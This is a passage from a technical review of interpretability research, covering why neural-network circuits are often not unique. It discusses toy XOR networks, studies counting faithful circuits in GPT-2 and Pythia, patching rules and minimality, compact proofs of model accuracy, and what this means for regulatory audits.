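| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs "yes" when the bits differ, and both circuits do the same under zero patching. No single neuron can do this, so both circuits are cardinally minimal. But {p, q} computes the answer as "a without b, or b without a", while {r, s} computes it as "at least one, but not both". Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place one algorithm in different parts of the network.

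A single neuron's role can also be ambiguous. Neuron r takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A researcher who sets the threshold between 0 and 1 will read it as "at least one bit is on", and one who sets it between 1 and 2 will read it as "both bits are on". Both readings are consistent with the full network's output, because p and q already determine that output.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

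Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and learned XOR, the same task as the network above. They searched this network for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tested each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept the 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. It then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, listing every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. This produced an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

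The algorithm-first search started from a logical formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, testing each match with interchange interventions. XOR can be written in 56 ways with at most three levels of gates. The search tried only two of these formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each. So even a test that intervenes on internal values did not single out one algorithm.

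Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

Training affected the counts but did not solve the problem. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits and increased the total number of interpretations, but had no significant effect on the algorithm-first counts.

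These totals overstate the variety because they include circuits that contain smaller faithful circuits, so a perfect circuit with a useless extra connection counts as a second one. They also miss some circuits, because the search in the experiments on size and training skipped those with more than about 70% of the components and excluded gates spread over several neurons. The exact figures therefore matter less than the finding that networks rarely had only one explanation.

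Choosing the smallest circuit does not always leave a single explanation. In the four-neuron example, more than one circuit ties for smallest. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last four layers, with only ten neurons, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output on the training images. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 faithful circuits. These circuits differ only in those four layers, so they are weak evidence that large networks contain thousands of different mechanisms.

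### Three reasons why circuits differ

Two circuits may differ because each contains only part of the same redundant mechanism. Suppose ten neurons all detect the same thing, and the model answers "yes" if at least four of them are on. Any four of these neurons form a minimal circuit, so there are 210 minimal circuits, and some pairs of them share no neurons. All 210 are parts of one mechanism, which can be fully described as ten detectors of which any four are enough.

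The model may also contain several mechanisms for the same behaviour. The four-neuron XOR network runs two procedures in parallel on every input. Another model might use one procedure for some prompts and a different one for others.

Finally, the difference may be an artefact of the search. A search can delete components that would have interfered with a circuit, leaving a circuit that does the task in a way the full model never does. The circuit for a nonsense grammar task, described earlier, is an extreme case. In a milder case, the search keeps an edge that does almost nothing because it passes the cutoff by chance.

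All of these circuits can pass the same output test, so we need experiments on the full model to tell the cases apart. One such experiment is to patch several circuits at once. The ten-detector model still works after losing one four-neuron circuit, but not after losing two that don't overlap. Likewise, the XOR network still works after losing either {p, q} or {r, s}, but not after losing both. If a model kept its behaviour after losing every circuit a search had found, another part of the model would have to be producing that behaviour.

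Joint patching can't distinguish one redundant mechanism from several, because both fail in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the information the components carry. The ten detectors are interchangeable because they all carry the same signal. In the XOR network, s is on only when both bits are on, and neither p nor q carries that information. Setting s to 0 on the input (1, 1) changes the network's answer to "yes", as the circuit {r, s} predicts and {p, q} does not. If the mechanisms handle different prompts, an easier test is to run each circuit on the prompts where the search found the other.

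### Small groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz's second experiment initially appears to show several mechanisms. It used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values at the last token with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" After patching, the model preferred the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons in the same way never changed the preferred answer.

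Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Far fewer than 12 neurons were usually enough to change the model's answer. The smallest subset that changed the Lion King answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and on some other questions a single neuron was enough. Sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

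Adding up the neurons' separate effects can explain this result, since the sum predicted the effect of a subset fairly well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and many pairs of five-neuron subsets don't overlap. If the neurons' effects stay the same but the lead is 5, reversing it takes eleven neurons, and any two groups of eleven out of twelve must overlap.

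The data fit this account. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, so the exact split is tentative. Still, these subsets look more like samples of one redundant signal than rival mechanisms.

The experiment tests which neurons can change an answer, not which ones produce it. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also removed a median of 85% to 92% of the lead. Part of the effect is therefore general disruption, and a subset of neurons that reverses the answer need not encode "Simba".

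### 75 circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for redundancy in whole circuits. Their copying task, described earlier, had five conditions: four bands of words, grouped by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and a mixed control set. They ran ACDC on three samples from each condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.39 between two circuits from the same band and 0.37 between two from different bands. Overlap was slightly lower across bands in every model, and the circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. A researcher who looked only at structure might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

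The circuits showed little sign of specialisation when run on the other bands. In the four larger models, they averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and only one to three points less on the others. The strict common core, made up of the edges shared by all five conditions, was less accurate than the full circuits, but using the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of that gap. The same kind of shared core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy on a second task, subject-verb agreement.

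They also report that adding one band's "specific" edges, defined as edges found in only one condition, to the common core helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. This result is harder to interpret because in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that they added every edge outside the core. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, but not that their most distinctive edges do.

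The one sizeable exception to the good transfer was in the largest model, where circuits found on common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rare words, while circuits found on rare words were right on 92% of prompts with common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Their explanation is plausible, because in the agreement task circuit size did not vary consistently with word frequency, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

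A positive control showed that the method can detect different mechanisms. The control used small transformers trained on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to give an answer it had memorised. In six of the models, patching confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling the memorised answer depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same cue had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different cues. A circuit was right 99.9% of the time on its own cue and 58% of the time on the other, where guessing would give 50%.

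This control makes it unlikely that the copying models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but it does not rule out two mechanisms that both run on every prompt. In the XOR network, {p, q} and {r, s} would each transfer perfectly between any two sets of inputs, even though they compute the answer differently. Transfer tests therefore support the "one mechanism" in the paper's title only in a limited sense.

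Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they report this for the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in the network (for example, layer 23 of 24). By then the state may already contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the model found it.

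Their removal tests are better evidence against a second independent mechanism. With any one of the 75 circuits patched, the full model answered at most 0.4% of prompts correctly, so no complete alternative remained outside that circuit. Somani's quotation-mark model, by contrast, had a second route to most of its answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results could equally mean that the model itself contains redundant routes or that many different small subgraphs merely pass the test. They say that only patching several circuits together could provide specific evidence of redundancy in the model.

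### Different signals on different prompts

The copying experiment changed the words in a prompt but kept its structure. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) changed the structure and found what look like different mechanisms.

ACC++ traces a circuit for one prompt at a time without the usual patching. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it identifies which parts of the earlier components' outputs made the head attend to a particular word. It removes the most influential parts one by one until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

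They applied it to indirect object prompts with two orders of names. In the ABBA order (Mary, John, John, Mary), the correct name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to". In the BABA order, the correct name comes second, as in "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". They combined both orders with 15 different wordings.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order, and wording made no obvious difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups based on wording. In a multilingual model, they grouped first by sentence template and then by language.

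One of GPT-2's name mover heads, head 9 in the tenth layer, appeared in the typical circuit whether the correct name came first or second, but it received very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify the correct name when it comes first, and on those prompts the head received more general signals about repetition and sentence structure.

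This is the best evidence from a language model that some differences between circuits reflect different ways of computing the answer. A list of heads would not have shown the difference, because the same head copies the name in both cases. The evidence is incomplete. Franco and colleagues caution that a language model judged the labels, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals met their statistical standard for interpretability. A direct test would be to transfer the "second item" signal to the first name in an ABBA prompt and check whether the head then followed the signal.

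The result also suggests that a task may not have a single circuit. A search that averages over both orders may return a mixture of two mechanisms that the model never uses in full on any one prompt.

### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the most extreme differences, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small by training a switch for each edge. The training rewarded circuits that used few edges, did the task with everything else set to zero, and left the remaining edges unable to do it. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

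For indirect objects, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name on every test prompt, and both complements scored about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The circuits had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. Without the penalty, different random starting points gave overlaps of 18% to 26%, so the penalty causes much of the divergence. Using it is reasonable for showing that such circuits exist, but the results don't show how often an ordinary search would find them.

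When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, the resulting circuits averaged more than 900 edges each but had only 11 in common. They conclude that there is no common core. But they also report that these 11 edges, run by themselves, still give the right name more than 90% of the time.

Three of the 11 edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in the eleventh layer, and from there to the output. Chen and colleagues call none of the three indispensable, because deleting any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. Deleting any two lowers the full model's accuracy to about 31%, far below guessing, which they do not explain. The three-edge circuit needs all three edges, because they form its only path from input to output.

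This small circuit may be an artefact. Wang and colleagues classified the same head as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, no edge carries information about where the head should attend, so it presumably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the score of a name that appears twice about twice as much as that of a name that appears once, and the right name would get the higher score. In the full model, this head makes the right answer less likely. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves the task only because the search removed everything that normally directs the head's attention. Measuring the head's attention in the three-edge circuit would test this.

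The trick may matter to the other circuits too. All 20 contain these three edges, and removing the edges lowers the circuits' average accuracy to 52%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited the edges, they could not find a circuit with accuracy above 80%. They did find accurate circuits without the edges when they searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, and they take this as evidence that the edges are avoidable. But each of those tasks is easier than the combined one. For example, a circuit can get every ABBA prompt right by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name repeats.

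The number of different circuits that pass depends heavily on the test. Edge Pruning, another search method, found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to produce the right name. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when they had to match the model's full output distribution. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC with the attention heads in different orders. With resample patching, the circuits averaged 353 edges and shared 174, or about half. With zero patching, they averaged 2,195 edges and shared 302, or about 14%. Stricter matching and more natural patched values both made the circuits more alike, which would be expected if some of the variety came from circuits that do the task in ways the model does not.

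Chen and colleagues add a theoretical argument for why different circuits should exist. Twenty components allow over a million possible circuits, so if their outputs can take only 1,000 distinguishable values, many circuits must share a value. They extend this proof to large networks by assuming that the effects of edges are approximately additive. But two circuits with matching outputs may both differ from the model. To rule this out, they assume that the logits of any pruned circuit stay close to the model's, which is already a strong form of output faithfulness. The argument makes it plausible that different circuits produce the same output, but it doesn't establish that different faithful circuits exist.

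### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that different circuits for the same behaviour do not make the same mistakes. One might expect them to share mistakes if they differed only because each was a sample of one redundant mechanism.

Mahale studied whether two analysts who examine the same model with the same tool would reach the same conclusion. They would need to if companies submitted circuits as documentation under the EU's AI Act. Mahale varied seven settings in a search for the circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

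The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. A fixed rule produced a short statement of each circuit's size and which layers were responsible. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, pointed to early layers, and the next, from 28%, pointed to late ones. The statements differed in 73% of pairs, and much of this disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still had different statements, compared with 38% for random circuits.

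To compare what the circuits did, Mahale checked which prompts each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts. Some agreement is inevitable, so Mahale also computed Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 for these circuits and 1 for identical ones. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got wrong barely helped predict which ones another got wrong. Mahale presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits seemed interchangeable.

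The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | copying | indirect objects |
| What varied | words in the prompts | seven search and evaluation settings |
| Patching | resampling for all 75 circuits | seven kinds |
| Size of circuits | one threshold per model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Accuracy | at least 80% of the model's, above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
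| Main test of function | average accuracy on other inputs | whether circuits get the same prompts right |

Many of Mahale's circuits barely do the task. About a third have only ten edges, and average accuracy at the low end was 51%, close to guessing. We have no reason to expect two such circuits to fail on the same prompts. The selection rule partly explains why they were included. It rejected hardly any circuits scored on comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does, and circuits scored this way make up 52% of the total. A circuit can be necessary in this sense and still be unable to produce the answer by itself.

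The studies also varied different things, but both found that the choice of prompts had little effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and found little change in function. In Mahale's study, fixing the random sample of prompts reduced the share of conflicting statements by only 0.1 percentage points and fixing the prompt variant reduced it by 0.8, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it by 14. Most of the variety in Mahale's circuits therefore comes from the analyst's choices, which Bayat Makou and colleagues held constant.

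But weak circuits and varied settings don't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%. The circuits in the copying study might do no better on the same test. In the four larger models, pairs of those circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Given their average accuracies of 88% to 96%, they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their average accuracy transfers well, but this is little evidence that they succeed and fail on the same prompts.

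The low agreement between the two circuits weakens the claim that they are interchangeable, but it doesn't imply that they use different mechanisms. Some mistakes may come from the values patched into the complement, which carry information from another prompt. Running one circuit twice with different patched values would show how often the two runs agree. If their kappa were also near zero, low agreement between two circuits would not be evidence about their mechanisms. If it were high, the circuits would be failing for different reasons, and neither would be a good explanation of the model's answer to a particular prompt.

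Chen and colleagues' two indirect-object circuits would be good candidates for joint patching. They share 96 edges, and each also has its own, 1,062 in one and 1,193 in the other. An experimenter could leave the shared edges alone and patch the two unshared sets in the full model, first separately and then together. If GPT-2 still predicted the right name with either set patched but not with both patched, the unshared edges would be redundant parts of what the model uses. If it still predicted the name with both patched, the model would not need either set, and most of the difference between the two circuits would be a product of the search.

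## Whether a small, certified circuit must be the mechanism

A researcher who had every guarantee described so far might argue like this:

1. The circuit provably matches the model on every input in a region.
2. It still matches when values in the rest of the network change.
3. Removing anything from the circuit breaks the match.
4. Therefore the circuit is what the model uses.

All three premises can be true of a circuit that leaves out half of what the model does. The first concerns only outputs, and a network with two routes to an answer can have the same outputs as a circuit with only one of them. The second adds a proof that the other components can change without affecting the answer, but this doesn't show that they play no role. Even a proof that covered every possible change would show only that the model can do without them while the circuit is intact. A proof that covers fewer changes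 is weaker still. When the patched values come from near-copies of the input, even an empty circuit passes if the radius is small enough.

The third premise is the easiest to misread. Tests of minimality remove a component from the circuit while patching the rest of the model, so they show that the component is indispensable when nothing outside the circuit can perform its function. In the intact model, something else may always be performing the same function.

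### One network under three patching rules

In the XOR network used earlier to compare kinds of minimality, v1 carries x₂, v2 and v3 each carry x₁, v4 and v5 each carry x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂.

An experimenter can patch components with zeros or with values from other inputs. Joint patching takes all the values from the same input, while independent patching takes each component's value from a separate input.

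| Patched values | Faithful circuits | Subset-minimal circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 16 | {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} |
| Joint, from any one input | 16 | the same five |
| Independent, from any inputs | 2 | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |

On the input (0, 1), the right answer is 1. The circuit {v1} still outputs 1 if all the patched values come from (1, 0), because v2 to v5 are then all 1 and cancel in pairs. But if v2 gets its value from (1, 0) and v3 to v5 get theirs from (0, 0), then v2 is 1 and v3 is 0, so they no longer cancel and the output flips to 0.

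The same reasoning applies to every circuit. If a circuit outputs x₂ by itself, its complement must cancel to 0 on every input, so the complement contributes nothing under joint patching, whichever input the patched values come from. Conversely, a circuit that passes under joint patching also passes under zero patching, because patching from (0, 0) sets everything to 0. Under independent patching, any component outside the circuit that can change will flip the output when it changes alone, so v6, which never changes, is the only component that can be left out.

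Hadad and colleagues define a patching-robust circuit using joint patching. A circuit in this network can therefore be subset-minimal and robust for every input and every patched value their definition allows, and still be one of five such circuits. Independent patching allows every combination of values, as the closure condition in their monotonicity theorem requires. Under independent patching, the five components that greedy search returns form the only minimal circuit.

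Independent patching may not be the better rule. Since v2 and v3 both copy x₁, the model never reaches a state where they differ, and one could argue that failing in such states shouldn't count against a circuit. But if we exclude those states, it's hard to say why v1 should be the real source of the answer. The pair {v2, v4} also outputs x₂, and the components outside it cancel just as those outside {v1} do. The only advantage of {v1} is that it's smaller. Independent patching avoids this arbitrary choice by keeping nearly every component. In a trained network, where few components are constant, it would probably return most of the model unless the tolerance were large.

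### Minimal circuits that survive any patch

Independent patching doesn't guarantee a single circuit either. For example, a network could output y = a OR b, where a and b both copy an input bit x. If we want to explain only its output at x = 1, the circuit {a} outputs 1 whatever value b receives, and {b} outputs 1 whatever value a receives. The empty circuit fails, because patching both components with 0 gives 0. So {a} and {b} are both cardinally minimal and robust to any patch, though each omits a component that plays the same role as the one it keeps.

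Including the other input solves the problem in this network. At x = 0, the circuit {a} fails if b receives a 1, so only {a, b} is faithful on both inputs. But the problem returns if a, b and c all copy x and the network outputs the majority value. Any two copies then determine the output whatever the third receives, but one copy alone does not. The circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are therefore all cardinally minimal, on every input and under every patch. A stronger robustness proof could not rule any of them out, because there are no inputs or patched values left to add.

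This kind of ambiguity is familiar in formal explainability, where researchers prove that a set of input features is a sufficient reason for a model's prediction. This means that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their current values, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, the income and the guarantor are each a minimal sufficient reason for the approval.

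Hadad and colleagues note that circuits resemble sufficient reasons, and their hitting-set method has a close counterpart in research on sufficient reasons. For one fixed input and a single layer of independently patched components, the two ideas coincide, with component values in place of features. One difference is that some patching methods make faithfulness non-monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful.

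The proof supports treating a certified circuit as a sufficient reason, meaning that its components are enough to fix the output, within the tolerance, for the inputs and patched values the proof covers. It doesn't follow that the model uses only these components.

### What minimality leaves out

In the OR network, a minimal circuit leaves out a redundant component. Minimal circuits can also leave out components that cancel, as in the network max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x, which Hadad and colleagues used to show how greedy search gets stuck. For x between 0 and 1, the last term alone gives the right output. So does the first term alone, because max(0, x) equals x in this range. Both one-term circuits are minimal, and both pass under zero patching and joint patching.

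The model computes the middle term on every input, and deleting that term alone would double the output. But no minimal circuit contains it, so pooling the components of every minimal circuit would still miss it.

Someone who wants to edit a network needs to know about a cancelling term, even though the term makes no net difference. One could argue that it therefore isn't part of the mechanism, and leaving it out may be fine for describing the function the network computes. Anyone editing GPT-2 would likewise need to know about its negative and backup name movers, even though the indirect object circuit matches the model's average output better without them.

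Philosophers have asked similar questions about which parts of a brain or cell belong to a mechanism. In 2007 Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. In the XOR network, v1 to v5 pass because flipping any of them flips the output and each varies with the network's input. v6 fails because no input changes it.

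This test includes the cancelling components that minimality leaves out, but it can miss redundant ones. In the OR network at x = 1, changing either a or b alone doesn't affect the output, so a simple version of the test would exclude both. A minimal circuit includes only one of them, although the model runs both.

### A test for a unique minimal circuit

Sometimes a minimal circuit is the only one. If the faithfulness predicate is monotonic, we can check this with little computation by deleting each of the circuit's components from the full model, one at a time. If every deletion breaks faithfulness, no other minimal circuit exists.

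Each tested component is then a blocking set by itself, so every faithful circuit must contain all the tested components. Testing a circuit of 12 neurons would take only 12 queries.

Under independent patching, the five-component XOR circuit passes this test. The circuits in the OR network at x = 1 and the three-copy network fail, because those models still work when any one copy is removed. The test is reliable only under monotonicity. With zero patching, for example, deleting v1 from the full XOR network breaks it, so {v1} would pass, even though {v2, v4} is faithful and doesn't contain v1.

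Even a unique minimal circuit may not show how the model works. The four-neuron XOR network discussed earlier runs two procedures in parallel, {p, q} and {r, s}. If we patch independently and require the right answer on all four inputs, deleting any one neuron breaks the network, so the only minimal circuit is the whole network. This circuit correctly includes all four neurons, since each affects the answer, but it doesn't show that there are two procedures or which neurons belong to each.

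### Proofs that require an explanation

A verifier can certify a circuit without anyone knowing what its components do. By contrast, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the length of a proof to measure how well they understood a model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they proved lower bounds on the full model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to cover some inputs without running the model on them, and justifying this takes knowledge of how the model works.

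The main models were 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers it attends to.

One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right on 5, 12, 40, 9, we only need to check simpler sequences that have the same largest number, 40, and the same last number, 9, and contain at most one of 5 and 12. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on 5, 12, 40, 9, which is a mixture of them. This leaves far fewer cases to check than the 16.8 million possible sequences.

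| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use the way attention increases with size | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

With the refinement, knowledge of the model can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose two terms both depend on a quantity y. The first is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, and the second is the reverse. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately gives a lower bound of 0. If the prover knows that the second term depends almost entirely on y, they can move its average for each value of y into the first term, which brings the bound close to 10.

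The proof assumes the most damaging possible values for everything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It resembles patching, except that patching uses typical values. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation better, though the clearest of these trends had an R² of only 0.41.

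*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, regardless of how researchers found it. Its measure of simplicity is more informative than a count of components, because an arbitrary list of neurons doesn't help anyone skip a case. But it doesn't make explanations unique. For example, one can prove that the OR network outputs 1 at x = 1 by looking at a and ignoring b.

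A weak bound is also hard to interpret. In one version of the proof, Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

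*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to a harder case, transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that the total starts again from 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had described what the MLP block does in such models, but only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral that is largest for the right answer. This explanation let them bound the block's error without checking all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

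Another obstacle is that someone has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which describes the activations in many layers with a single list of features. In language models trained on children's stories, this method gives meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. Some of the error arises because several features usually act on the same neuron, and the strongest contributes only 30% of the total on average. A training penalty raised this share to 60% and left the reconstructed activations almost as accurate.

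### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs have also helped judge between two explanations of networks that compose permutations. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to identify which of the 120 possible rearrangements has the same effect as carrying out one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. The matrices come from irreducible representations, the building blocks of all the ways to represent a group by matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experimental setup and concluded instead that neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, for example by where a particular object ends up, and that the network uses these classes to rule out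 wrong answers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 of these networks and tried to turn the explanations into proofs, using the following steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, meaning its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.
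3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's margin could fall short of this.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible shortfall.

If the idealised margin is at least 6 and the shortfall is at most 4, the real network must be right. If the shortfall could be 7, the proof can't count that pair.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The matrix explanation treated the network's nonlinear step as a black box, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from it either. They then found structure that both explanations missed. Multiplying by the matrices only shuffles a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors. An idealised network with this structure treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once is enough to check all 14,400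 pairs of rearrangements.

The new explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The bound was 0% for about half of the networks, many of which didn't have the proposed structure. Some had no neuron for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the neurons didn't share a vector that the explanation required them to share. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither fault. All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier descriptions, so these differences were found through the failed proofs.

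The earlier explanations turned out to be compatible. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one of its inputs fits their description if and only if it fits both the matrix and the coset descriptions. Each of the earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how they work together. The combined explanation also shows why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare kind.

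Causal interventions had not settled the question. The coset paper reported interventions consistent with its explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that can't work that way. Compact proofs can instead fail to support an explanation that is partly right, as happened when the coset explanation got a bound of 0%. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% may only mean that the proof was too pessimistic.

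### Whether there has to be one explanation

Méloux and colleagues, who counted the explanations of tiny networks, discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One alternative is to require only that it help people predict or control the model.

An explanation can predict the network's output and still fail this standard. In the OR network, {a} and {b} each predict the output at x = 1. But someone who disables a to stop the network from outputting 1 will fail, because b is still running. Predicting the result of every such intervention requires knowing that either component alone is enough to produce a 1. Two explanations that agree about every intervention of interest can both meet the standard, and then it hardly matters which one people use.

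Explanatory pluralists in the philosophy of science hold that one thing can have several correct explanations, which serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. Work on group-operation networks offers some support for this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks which seem to add in different ways all follow one abstract algorithm, based on approximate cosets. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the irreducible representations a network uses vary from one random seed to the next, and lists this as an open problem. These findings are compatible because networks can share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at another.

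Pluralism doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, however, because those explanations shared both a purpose and a type of simplification.

The opposing view is that there should be one true account. Méloux and colleagues link this expectation to a human preference for coherent explanations and definite conclusions, but that preference is no reason to think networks will provide them. Mahale makes the more practical argument that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting circuit evidence in regulatory documents only if the most common conclusion accounts for a large enough share of all reasonable analyses. Even the most lenient version of this proposal requires 80%, about twice the share Mahale found for GPT-2.

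A regulator could easily get auditors to agree by requiring them all to use the same search, patching method and random seed. Every auditor of the OR network might then report {a}, and they would all be wrong about what happens when a fails. The regulator would do better to ask for claims that stay the same whichever circuit a search returns, such as "either a or b is enough" or "any two of the three copies decide the answer". A single circuit can't express these claims, because it is only a list of parts.

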